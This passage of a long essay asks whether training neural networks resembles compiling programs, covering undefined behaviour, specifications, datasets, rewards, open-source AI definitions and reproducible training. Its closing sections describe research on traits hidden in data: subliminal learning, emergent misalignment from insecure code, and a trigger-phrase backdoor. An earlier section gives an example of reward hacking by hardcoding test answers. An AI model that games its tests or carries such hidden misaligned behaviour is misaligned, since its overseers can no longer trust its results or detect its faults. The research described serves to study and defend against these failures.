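Very few people use a verified compiler. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that GCC, Clang and the standard compilers for Java and Rust all have bugs and no proof of correctness. A critic might argue that people govern ordinary software anyway, so governing software can't depend on semantic preservation, and it would be unfair to demand it of neural networks.

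The critic is right that governing a binary doesn't require a proof. But the bugs Csmith found count as bugs only because C has a definition. In the case of the two bytes, C's rules for comparing a signed byte with an unsigned one determine the answer, so nobody had to ask the programmer what the function was for or judge whether 1 was reasonable. Separate teams had built their compilers to the same definition, so Yang and colleagues could also use majority voting, and they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. An unverified compiler is still meant to preserve a program's semantics, and people can show when it hasn't.

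For Eline, the difference lies in what happens after a bug report. Developers can reliably find and fix the fault in the compiler's source code, and they keep a test that shows whether it has come back. Users rely on this more than on the compiler having no bugs. This account matches how people treat compilers, and it covers the "correct" part of governing something, though it assumes that everyone can agree on what a fault is.

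Lee Pike sets a stricter standard in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025). Pike argues that people run compilers so often that even 99.9% reliability would be hopeless, and that the error rate has to be well under one in a billion. Pike calls a compiler that ever generates bad code "a broken compiler". Real compilers meet Eline's standard, but by Pike's, the ones that Yang and colleagues tested were broken. Of a million random programs generated by Csmith, the best version of LLVM miscompiled about two and the best version of GCC about 54. These programs are deliberately odd, so the rate for ordinary code was surely much lower, but nobody seems to have measured whether it met Pike's figure.

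The language definition has weaknesses too. The C standard is a long document in English, and Leroy considers the match between CompCert's formal semantics and that standard perhaps the most delicate thing users have to trust. Yang and colleagues add that nobody ever wrote precise specifications for many of the steps inside mainstream compilers. These gaps leave some disputes open, but they affect only a small part of what compilers do.

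Pike also expects a compiler to be deterministic, so that the same program with the same settings always gives the same binary. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from a software security company, treats determinism as the fundamental difference between compilers and language models that write code. Determinism is useful, especially for reproducing a bug, but it is separate from semantic preservation. The Ubuntu version of GCC got the two bytes wrong every time, while a compiler could choose different registers on every run and still preserve the meaning of every program. Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert's register allocator may not always make the same choices, which would be harmless because CompCert checks the allocator's output. Training can be repeatable too, so determinism alone can't distinguish it from compilation.

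### Where the source program has no meaning

The guarantee of semantic preservation applies only to source programs that cannot go wrong. When a C program runs into undefined behaviour, for example by adding 1 to the largest possible `int`, the standard allows the binary to do anything. Yang and colleagues report that several compilers treated `(x+1)>x` as always true, yet computed the largest `int` plus 1 as the smallest `int`. The standard permits both results because it leaves the overflow undefined, but no programmer would expect them together.

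Undefined behavior can do real damage. Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely, contained a check meant to keep that code confined. After a routine cleanup of the source, the check included the expression `1<<32`, which shifts a 32-bit integer one place further than the language allows. Because the result is undefined, the compiler was allowed to turn the check into an instruction that does nothing, and it did. The compiler followed the language definition even though nobody wanted this result.

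So semantic preservation doesn't ensure that a binary does what people intended, even when the compiler has no bugs. But the conditions under which it holds are published. A programmer can look up the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and try to avoid them, though this is hard. Yang and colleagues found that several libraries written to make arithmetic safe performed undefined operations during their own checks. Language designers can also extend the guarantee to more programs, as CompCert's version of C does by giving signed overflow a definite result. For other errors, CompCert's *Module Complements*, part of its published proof, shows that if every run of the source begins with a certain sequence of inputs and outputs, then so does every run of the binary, even if the source goes wrong afterwards.

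The condition also means that some translations that look suspicious are correct. Trail of Bits asked three language models to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python, and all three wrote `n + 1`. Trail of Bits objects that this changes the meaning, because Python's integers can grow without limit, whereas C leaves overflow undefined. The translation is correct by Leroy's definition, because it gives the same answer wherever the C function has one, and C allows any behavior elsewhere. Trail of Bits makes a better point when it says that the programmer might have been relying on what one particular compiler did on overflow. That intention was never in the source, so no faithful translation could be expected to keep it.

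### A faithful translation of the wrong program

A compiler also does not check whether the source program is the one its author wanted. As Trail of Bits puts it, compilers "don't try to prove your program correct". If a programmer means to write a function that returns the larger of two digits but types `a < b ? a : b`, the function returns the smaller digit, which is wrong for 90 of the 100 pairs. CompCert will compile this function correctly, and its correctness theorem will hold.

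Semantic preservation lets people look for such mistakes in the source instead of the binary. CompCert's developers state this as a theorem. They define a specification as a set of acceptable behaviours, which can be as loose as "the program does not go wrong" or as tight as "the program prints a prime number then terminates with code 0". If every behaviour of the source is in the set, and the set excludes going wrong, then every behaviour of the binary is in it too. A proof that the C function returns the larger of two integers therefore also holds for the machine code. Less formal checks carry over too, so a colleague who spots the `<` in the source has found the fault in the binary without opening it. This supports the hidden premise for binaries better than any general remark about understanding how compilers work.

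A compiler preserves only what the language treats as part of a program's meaning. Code that handles secret keys often has to take the same time whatever the key is, since an attacker who can measure its timing may work out the secret. C has no way to state that requirement, and running time isn't part of a program's observable behaviour, so an optimizer may speed up some cases and expose the key while still preserving that behaviour. Programmers used to avoid this by writing the sensitive parts in assembly language. Trail of Bits has since extended LLVM so that programmers can tell the compiler to keep the timing constant.

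## What a specification is and whether training has one

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two digits but writes one that returns the smaller. A verified compiler will translate it faithfully, mistake included. The binary matches the C source, so the mistake only shows up when someone compares them with the specification. The compiler analogy treats the data and the goal of training as a source program, but they might be a specification instead, or neither.

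### Correctness jurisdiction

Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, catalogued overlapping meanings of the word in computer science and concluded that no single agreed meaning stands up to scrutiny. The philosopher Raymond Turner's account focuses on authority, which is what matters for control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes him as saying that something is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the two disagree, the artifact is at fault and somebody has to fix it.

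Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, uses the greatest common divisor as an example, but the larger of two digits works as well:

z is the larger of x and y if z equals x or y, and z is at least as great as both.

By itself this is only mathematics. It describes a relation between three numbers and doesn't refer to any program. It becomes a specification when someone decides that a program P has to agree with it, which in Turner's form means:

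For all x, y and z, if P returns z for x and y, then z is the larger of x and y.

The definition allows only 8 for the inputs 3 and 8, so a program that returns 3 is faulty. A program that never returns anything still meets the condition, so a practical specification would also require the program to return an answer.

The same definition can also serve as a theory, or model, of a program. Turner imagines people who find a program written on a piece of paper, in a language they don't understand. They run it on a series of inputs and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. If another run gives a different number, they revise the guess and leave the program alone, whereas they would correct the program if the definition were its specification. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Turner's everyday example, in which a buyer whose computer doesn't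 meet its specification expects the manufacturer to supply one that does, and would not be satisfied with a revised specification.

Many statements about neural networks are theories in this sense. Suppose a researcher comes across the nine-weight network, tries some pairs of digits and correctly reports that it returns the larger one. If the developer had wanted the smaller digit, the network would still be faulty, and no further study of its weights would reveal this. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point about machines in general. Wires may melt and change a machine's answers, but whether that is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, since a designer could have planned to use the melting.

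Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that a program doesn't need a purpose. A program written to compute one function may compute another instead and still be a good expression of an algorithm. That seems right, and it also applies to a set of weights. People can study a program or a set of weights without knowing what it is for, but then they can't say that it has gone wrong.

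Turner's account is an idealization, as both editions of the encyclopedia entry point out. Clients change their minds, some specifications turn out too expensive or physically impossible to meet, and others fail to capture what the client wanted. So revising a document once doesn't prove it was never a specification. It matters more whether people normally correct the document or the thing built from it, and why.

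### From an intention to machine code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero, divides software into six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source program, machine code and execution. In its example, the intention is the customers' wish for a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming call against it, and tell the phone to refuse any match. An algorithm is a procedure for doing this, such as keeping the numbers in order and searching by repeatedly halving the list. A programmer writes the algorithm in a language like C or Java, a compiler turns it into machine code, and a processor executes that code.

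Each level sets the standard for the levels below it, so a binary is judged against its source program. When GCC compiled the comparison of two bytes incorrectly, the fault was in the compiler, and the C program didn't need to change. The source program is in turn judged against the specification. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, warns against confusing the meaning that a program gets from its language with "an external specification of what it is supposed to do". The function with the mistyped `<` has a definite meaning in C, but it violates its specification.

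By the time a compiler runs, the programmer has already made nearly all the decisions about behaviour. The specification of the call filter doesn't cover callers who hide their numbers, or what the app should do if an update fails. The source program settles both, even if only by accident. The definition of the larger digit has no such gaps, but it doesn't give a method for finding the answer. A programmer could compare the two digits, calculate (a + b + |a − b|)/2, or store a table of 100 answers. Somebody has to choose a method and write it down before a compiler can do anything.

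Training starts from something that indicates what people want and ends with something a computer can run, with no readable program in between. Gradient descent therefore replaces the programmer at least as much as the compiler. Programmers can work from a specification, so the analogy would be stronger if training had one too. A specification should settle which outputs are acceptable for every input that matters, and people should normally correct the network when its outputs don't match the specification. The dataset, the loss, the reward and a written description of the wanted behaviour are all candidates.

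### The dataset

Karpathy's 2017 essay gives the role of specification to the dataset, which he says defines the wanted behaviour. A dataset can completely define the task of picking the larger of two digits, because a list of all 100 pairs with their right answers is the definition in table form. A network whose output differs from any entry is wrong.

Few interesting tasks are that small. The network that recognises handwritten digits takes 784 pixels, and if each pixel can have 256 shades, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. The 60,000 labelled ones are a negligible share. Nearly all the rest are meaningless noise, so it doesn't matter what the network does with them, but nobody can say exactly where the noise ends and the handwriting begins. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that in most cases the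 inputs a network will receive in use have no precise mathematical definition. People who want to specify a network's behaviour usually settle for specifying it in small regions around each training example.

Cordeiro and colleagues also discuss a specification that no dataset can express. A network f is robust around an image x̂ if small changes to the image make only small changes to the output. With ε and δ as small constants, and ‖·‖ as a measure of distance, this means:

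For every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The words "for every x" cover images outside the dataset, so Cordeiro and colleagues argue that networks can't learn robustness from data alone. Developers have to state it separately, then train for it or verify it. DeepMind (2019), Google's AI laboratory, listed important technical challenges for the field, including testing whether networks meet such specifications and training them to do so. Robustness fits Turner's account well, because if a change too small to see makes a car's vision system miss a pedestrian, the network is at fault. But robustness does little to determine which output is right, since a network that labels every image a 7 is perfectly robust.

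A dataset doesn't always determine the correct output, even for the examples it contains. Suppose an annotator has labelled a clearly written 8 as a 3, and the network classifies it as an 8. If the label were the specification, the network's output would be wrong. But a developer who notices the mismatch will change the label, because it only recorded what the annotator thought or happened to type. Developers also search for bad labels by looking at examples where a trained network assigns high probability to a different label. They are then using the network's output as evidence against the dataset's label, much as Turner's finders use a run of the program as evidence against their theory.

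Repairing labels doesn't deprive a dataset of all authority, since programmers also repair specifications that fail to capture what the client wanted. People hold a network to its labels in bulk, and if it gets a tenth of them wrong, they usually blame the network. Organisers of public benchmarks freeze the labels to keep scores comparable, so even a wrong label counts as the right answer. Turner describes a similar change in software projects, where analysts begin with a theory of what the client needs and revise it after interviews until everyone agrees to hold the system to it. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's description of a proposition that has "hardened into a rule". Training labels have hardened only partly, since people will overrule almost any one of them after a closer look at the example.

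Gradient descent pushes the network towards a wrong label just as it does towards a right one, so a developer who wants the network free of the error has to find it first.

### The loss

A loss formula is as precise as a program, but it doesn't describe any behaviour until someone supplies the desired outputs. For example, squared error works equally well for training a network to return the larger of two digits or the smaller. Combined with a dataset, the loss ranks networks by how well they do on those examples, but it doesn't specify which networks are acceptable unless a developer adds a threshold.

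In the pretraining of language models, the wanted output is whatever token came next in the text, and a low loss can conflict with what users want. Suppose that a collection of text contains the words "The capital of Australia is" many times, and that they continue with "Canberra" in 70% of cases and with "Sydney", which is wrong, in the other 30%. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each name as one token. If a network gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss at this position is

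−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.61, the lowest possible value. A network that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 1.39. So gradient descent will move the weights towards a network that repeats the mistake as often as people make it.

The formula and the calculation are both correct, but the loss measures how well a network predicts text, and people who ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia want an answer. Developers don't treat a lower loss as proof that those users are wrong. They usually keep the pretraining loss, which is very good at producing general ability, and then train the model further on chosen responses and rewards. The loss determines which way each weight moves during pretraining, but it isn't the standard for judging the finished assistant.

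### Rewards, and what people can verify

A reward scores outputs that the model produces itself, so developers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. This lets a reward apply to far more cases than a list of examples can. In Go, the rules determine the winner of every finished game, and they are the final standard for judging a network. If the network loses, its developers train it further. If it wins in a way that looks bizarre to experts, the experts should revise their ideas about good play. Winning at Go is probably the clearest case in which training has a real specification, though a loose one, because it applies to the result and not directly to individual moves.

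Karpathy's short 2025 essay *Verifiability* draws a general distinction from cases like this. In the 1980s, he wrote, computers could take over tasks that people could specify, such as typing and bookkeeping, which follow a fixed routine, whereas neural networks most easily take over tasks that people can verify. To be verifiable, a task must let the model start afresh, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. Karpathy thinks this explains why language models have improved so fast at mathematics and programming while lagging at creative and strategic work.

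In 2017, he had described the dataset as source code and training as compiling it. In the later essay, people instead specify an objective, and gradient descent searches for a network that does well on it. He doesn't mention compiling there, and he says that when nobody can verify the results, the "weaker means" available are imitation and hoping, "fingers crossed", that the ability will emerge through generalization. Training on verifiable tasks roughly turns a way of recognising good answers into a program that finds them, which a compiler can't do.

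Karpathy uses "specify" more narrowly than Turner does. He means writing down the procedure for a task, whereas Turner's specifications only have to determine what counts as correct. The definition of the larger digit contains no procedure for finding it, yet a short program can use the definition to check any proposed answer. In Turner's terms, a verifiable task has a specification that a computer can apply to one attempt at a time. This supports the analogy, because training on such tasks does start from something that can reasonably be called a specification.

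Two gaps remain, however. First, a specification applies to every input in its scope, but training checks only the attempts the model happens to make. Second, an automatic check often measures less than people want. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a function that returns the larger of two digits, and tests each attempt on the pairs (7, 4), (3, 8), (5, 5), (0, 9) and (6, 2). A function that stores these five answers and returns 0 for everything else earns the full reward, although it is right for only six of the 100 pairs (the sixth is 0 and 0). The developer would call this cheating and add more tests, which shows that the reward was a proxy for a specification the developer had in mind but had not fully turned into tests.

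Adding tests for all 100 pairs would solve the problem here, but many rewards can't be made complete in this way. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that exactly, but viewers may still regret the time they spent. A reward model trained on human rankings has even less authority as a specification. It can score any answer, but it is also a network trained on examples, and when it gives a high score to an answer that people plainly dislike, they have good reason to blame the reward model.

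### A written description of behaviour

The best candidate by name is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026, rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Such values apply even to conversations nobody foresaw, but they often don't determine the right response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI's *Inside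 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March about the previous version, says that the company treats it as a serious bug when training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the document, and then adjusts either the behaviour or the document. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so it is partly a standard and partly a plan. It has some authority, more than a dataset or a loss has, because people can cite it to show that a model is misbehaving. But OpenAI describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", and says that training can never cover all possible behaviours and that models may generalize in ways nobody intended. The document can be a specification, but it is not like a source program, because no known procedure turns its text into weights that are sure to comply with it.

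### Software that nobody fully specified

Much ordinary software has no complete specification either. Turner grants that real specifications are often vague and ill-defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it practically impossible to state formally what a highly complex program should do when it interacts with users and other systems. Testers often explore such a program without any theory of how it ought to behave. A new specification can also emerge from earlier incorrect design or use, as the encyclopedia says happened with Gmail's "resend" function. If people govern this kind of software, the lack of a full specification is not enough reason to dismiss neural networks.

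That objection is sound up to a point, since the makers of a word processor and the makers of a chatbot both work from intentions, incomplete documents, tests and user complaints. But a compiler needs a source program, not a specification, and ordinary software has a source program even when its specification is a few lines in an email. If the call filter's specification doesn't cover hidden numbers, some part of the source still determines what happens to those calls. The programmers can find that part and change it if they don't like the result, and they can expect the compiled app to match the source.

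Now suppose the developers had trained a network on old calls that users marked as wanted or unwanted. The weights also determine what happens to a call from a hidden number. But if the old calls include no calls from hidden numbers, the developers have no text specifying what the outcome should be, and they will probably have to run the network to find out what it is. If two of them disagree about whether the outcome is a fault, they can consult only the weights and their own idea of what the app was for. They can write a rule then, and it will apply from that point on, but they will have written it after training.

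Trained networks can still be correct or incorrect, and people can do more than measure how well they perform in experiments. A network that returns 3 for the pair 3 and 8 has given the wrong answer, whatever examples it learned from. Engineers can also write requirements for a network with a much harder job. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its required properties is that it must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Anyone can judge the network by that requirement without knowing its training data, loss or reward.

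## Whether training data work like source code

Programmers edit source code to change a program, rebuild the binary from it, and read it to find out what the binary will do. If a dataset is the source code of a neural network, as Karpathy proposed in *Software 2.0*, developers should be able to use the dataset in the same ways.

### The form in which people make changes

The GNU General Public License, the free software movement's best-known licence, requires anyone who distributes a binary to supply the source code as well. A company could evade that rule by supplying code with every name scrambled, so version 3 defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". OpenSSF, a software security foundation, reprints the definition in its glossary entry *Source code* (2025).

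The word "preferred" matters because people can also edit a binary directly. In the machine code for the function that returns the larger of two digits, replacing the byte `4F` with `4C` makes the conditional move act when a is less than b, so the function returns the smaller digit. But anyone who has the C source would change `>` to `<` there instead.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, applied this test to AI in its Open Source AI Definition, which its board approved in October 2024. Under this definition, the preferred form for changing a machine-learning system has three parts: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers have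 to say where others can get any data that are public or for sale, but they only have to describe data they can't share, such as medical records.

Many people objected to the definition. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called it terrible in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), because it allows secret training data and "for a neural network, the training data is the source code". Bruce Perens, who is credited with writing the original definition of open source, also regarded training data as source code, according to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025).

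The initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that equating training data with source code is a misunderstanding. People write the Linux kernel, can read it and can reliably rebuild it, whereas an AI system picks up its abilities during training, which even its creators find hard to repeat. Practitioners also don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. During the drafting, volunteers judged that the code for training and processing data was more important for making changes than the data themselves. That is plausible, since a developer who wants less spam in a collection of billions of documents will change the filtering program rather than edit the documents by hand. However, elsewhere in the same answers, the initiative lists "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form.

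In another answer, the initiative explains why it requires developers to include their training code. The older definition never required them to supply a compiler with their source code, because languages such as C have standards and any compiler that follows the standard will do. Training code has no standard. This is a good reason for the requirement, and it counts against the compiler analogy, because no standard specifies what two training procedures must have in common when they start from the same data.

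The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the General Public License, asks for more data but is more careful about calling it source code. FOSS Force quotes its position that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data, and the scripts that process them, respect users' freedom. An application trained on private medical records would therefore be nonfree, though the foundation thinks using it could be ethically excusable. In April 2026, according to a Slashdot report on "Responsible AI" licences, the foundation listed what users need to control such software: the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code of the surrounding tools. But Kooyman and Siewicz say in their slides on the *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* that the parts of a system that aren't software have no equivalent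 of source code. They want the data to be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch, not only train it further.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had the most practical version of this argument. It includes a program in its main archive only if the program's source code is included too. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed a rule, Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), that would have kept out any AI model released without its original training data or training program. Russ Allbery, another developer, thought there was a good initial case for counting the data as source code. Allbery argued that a trained model was clearly not the preferred form for making changes, because anyone retraining it would rather start with the existing dataset and add to it or filter it.

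Aigars Mahinovs disagreed in a message to the Debian mailing list (2025). He argued that a company that wants a language model for its own field takes a general model and trains it further on its own documents, so it starts with one "binary" and produces a more specialized one. He imagined a developer on a desert island who couldn't download half the internet again but could still adapt the finished model. An alternative proposal on the same list would have accepted a base model as a preferred form for modification in some cases.

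Mahinovs is right about how people work. Most developers who adapt a language model have never seen its pretraining data, and most could not afford to use them. But further training is more like writing new code and linking it to a library available only as a binary than like changing `4F` to `4C`. The developer still makes the change through data, and the old weights take the place of the data they don't have. Even this comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because linking leaves the library's instructions unchanged, while further training can change any weight in the model.

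The arrangement works well for adding things but less well for removing them. Another contributor to the Debian mailing list gave the example of a company that releases a model with a hidden bias towards its own products. People who had the training data could look for the examples responsible and, at least if the model was small, retrain the model without them. If they had only the weights, they would have to reverse-engineer the model, which is much harder. The contributor also expects source code to show how a program was made, including choices such as how to label the data, and said that weights don't show this.

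Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025. In a message quoted on the Debian mailing list, Allbery said that developers, Allbery included, hadn't thought about the question as thoroughly as they had believed. Debian's August 2026 vote on language models, *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian*, was about a different question.

GNU Backgammon came up in the debate as an old exception. It has been in Debian since 2001 and plays with a neural network whose weights come without any source in the sense of Zhou's proposal. Andrea Pappacoda, a Debian developer who supported the proposal, said in the conference talk *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)* (2025) that "nobody cared" for more than 20 years. The talk treats this as an old practice that language models have made people reconsider. It also suggests that people can accept a small network of unknown origin for a long time, at least when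 its mistakes do little harm.

### Building the same network twice

If a developer publishes both the training data and the weights, an outsider may still want to check that the weights came from those data. For ordinary software, reproducible builds let people check that a binary came from its source code. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy of the binary. If the copies match, nobody added anything between the source and the binary.

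Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that free software licences have always relied implicitly on this link between source and binary, and that trained models break it. The weights depend on the data and the training code, but also on the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software libraries and the type of hardware. A developer can publish all 17 components that the most demanding openness scheme requires, and a user who rebuilds the model may still get different weights.

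Training twice on the same data can produce different weights, partly because training uses random numbers. They set the initial weights, so two runs that draw different numbers start from different weights. They also determine the order of the examples, which matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. A developer can, in principle, remove both sources of variation by fixing the seed of the random number generator.

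A less obvious problem is that computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip and the number of chips. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but every later update builds on them.

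This matters more when rounding errors are larger. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens a language model predicted when it was split over two chips and over four. With a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with the more common 16-bit format.

A fixed seed and a "deterministic mode" can make a run repeatable on one machine, which is enough for some purposes. Hatta cites an argument from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, that people exaggerate how unrepeatable machine learning is. Hatta also cites an earlier project that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. But an outside auditor seldom has the same machines as the developer. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) set out to train a language model whose training anyone could check on ordinary hardware, including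 a laptop's processor.

Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several sources of disagreement between machines. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also prevents compilers from merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, because the merged instruction rounds once and separate instructions round twice. Ordinary compilers are therefore part of the reason that training isn't repeatable. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the team made all the other hardware do the same. The same seed gives different random numbers on different brands of chip, so they replaced the usual generators with one that computes each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Finally, they put the training text into a fixed order that doesn't depend on how many machines share the work.

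The result, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues published its data, its code and a copy of the model from every 100th training step. Nobody could replay the whole run on one home computer, so the plan is for many volunteers to check separate steps and together cover the run. Rhyner and colleagues report that training with this exactness takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

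Their own method, CertiSum, takes much less computation because it looks for sums that don't need rounding. The machine in the example above would get 1,008 in either order if it could keep four digits. In the 4-bit format, every number is one of a few simple values, such as 1.5 or 3, times a power of two. Products of such numbers are whole multiples of some small unit, and chips usually add them up with 24 bits of precision. If a quick check shows that a sum fits in those 24 bits, no step of the addition needs rounding, so every chip gets the same answer in any order. In training on a standard collection of web text, 99.2% of the sums in matrix multiplications needed no more than 24 bits. CertiSum calculates the rest exactly by a slower method. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights. In their tests on larger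 inputs, the method made each step take 12% to 61% longer.

So training can pass this test, though very few developers ensure that it does. Builds of ordinary software weren't automatically reproducible either, and Hatta notes that the free software community has worked on the problem for more than a decade. A bigger difference from ordinary software is the size of the job, because Debian can't retrain current large language models. Pappacoda mentions a project that trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 20 minutes, but its dataset was 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package at the time was one gigabyte.

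Exact rebuilds are also less useful for predicting what an edit will do to a network than to a compiled program. If a programmer changes `>` to `<` in the C function and recompiles it, one byte of the binary changes. Correcting one label and retraining alters one update, so every later update starts from slightly different weights, and nearly all the weights may end up different. If everything else is repeated exactly, the corrected label must have caused the whole difference between the two networks. Without exact repetition, the label's effect is mixed with the ordinary variation between runs, which may be larger.

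### Reading the data

A dataset is much harder to read than a C function, partly because of its size. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone could be shown every image and label in a training set and still not grasp what they amount to.

Size can't be the whole objection, since nobody has read all of a large operating system either. Programmers read the part that concerns them, and search tools and language models can now process much more. The Debian contributor who worried about hidden bias argued that finding a back door is never easy, even in source code, but that releasing the data makes it possible and people will build tools to help. This argument assumes that a careful enough reader would recognize a harmful example as harmful, or at least relevant, but two experiments from 2025 show that this is not always true.

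Cloud, Le and colleagues ran the first of these in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. This "teacher" then wrote continuations of lists of numbers, such as three-digit numbers separated by commas. The researchers filtered out any continuation that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

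The same thing happened with a worse trait. The researchers trained a teacher to behave badly in general, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the control groups. Language models asked to look for the trait in the data couldn't reliably find it.

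The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student were different models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The lists' effect depends on the weights the student starts with, which suggests that the lists contain no secret message about owls that any reader could learn to decode.

A network with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers question A with 3w and question B with w, and that w starts at 1. A developer trains the teacher on question A until w is 2, so its answer to A rises from 3 to 6 and its answer to B from 1 to 2. The developer then trains a student that also starts with w at 1 on a single example, which gives the answer to B as 2. The student's w moves to 2, and its answer to A becomes 6. Someone reading the example couldn't have learned this, because it doesn't mention A.

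Real networks have far too many weights for one example to fix them all, but Cloud and colleagues proved that a small step still goes the right way. Here is the argument for a network with one output. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher by a small amount ε in the direction Δ, which lists a change for every weight. For some input, let g be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output is now higher than the student's by about ε(g·Δ), where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

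2ηε(g·Δ) × g.

To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, take the product with Δ:

2ηε(g·Δ)².

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes also differ, so the formula no longer contains a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the network and trained a teacher to recognise digits in the normal way. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy just the teacher's three extra outputs. It still recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test.

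Subliminal learning is a serious problem for the idea that training data are source code. A back door in a C program may be well hidden, but a patient enough reader can find it because the text and the rules of C determine what the program does. The lists of numbers used in subliminal learning don't determine by themselves what a model learns. A defender of the analogy could count the model's starting weights as part of the source, and the experiments support this, but then much of the source is as hard to read as the binary.

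The second experiment used data that anyone could read and understand. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contain nothing about politics, people or AI. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the eight questions.

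Betley and colleagues then varied the data. Training on secure code had no such effect. In another version, the assistant's insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for it for use in a computer security class. The model trained on this version also wrote insecure code but gave almost no hostile answers, so the broad change didn't come from the code alone. A natural explanation is that the original examples show an assistant that quietly harms its users, and that the model learned to act like that kind of assistant in general.

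The explanation is good, but it came after the results. Before publishing, the researchers showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents, specialists who knew what was in the data, found the real results very surprising. They were in roughly the same position as a programmer reading source code.

In a third version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. The trained model gave hostile answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it wasn't, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

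### Tracing behaviour back to examples

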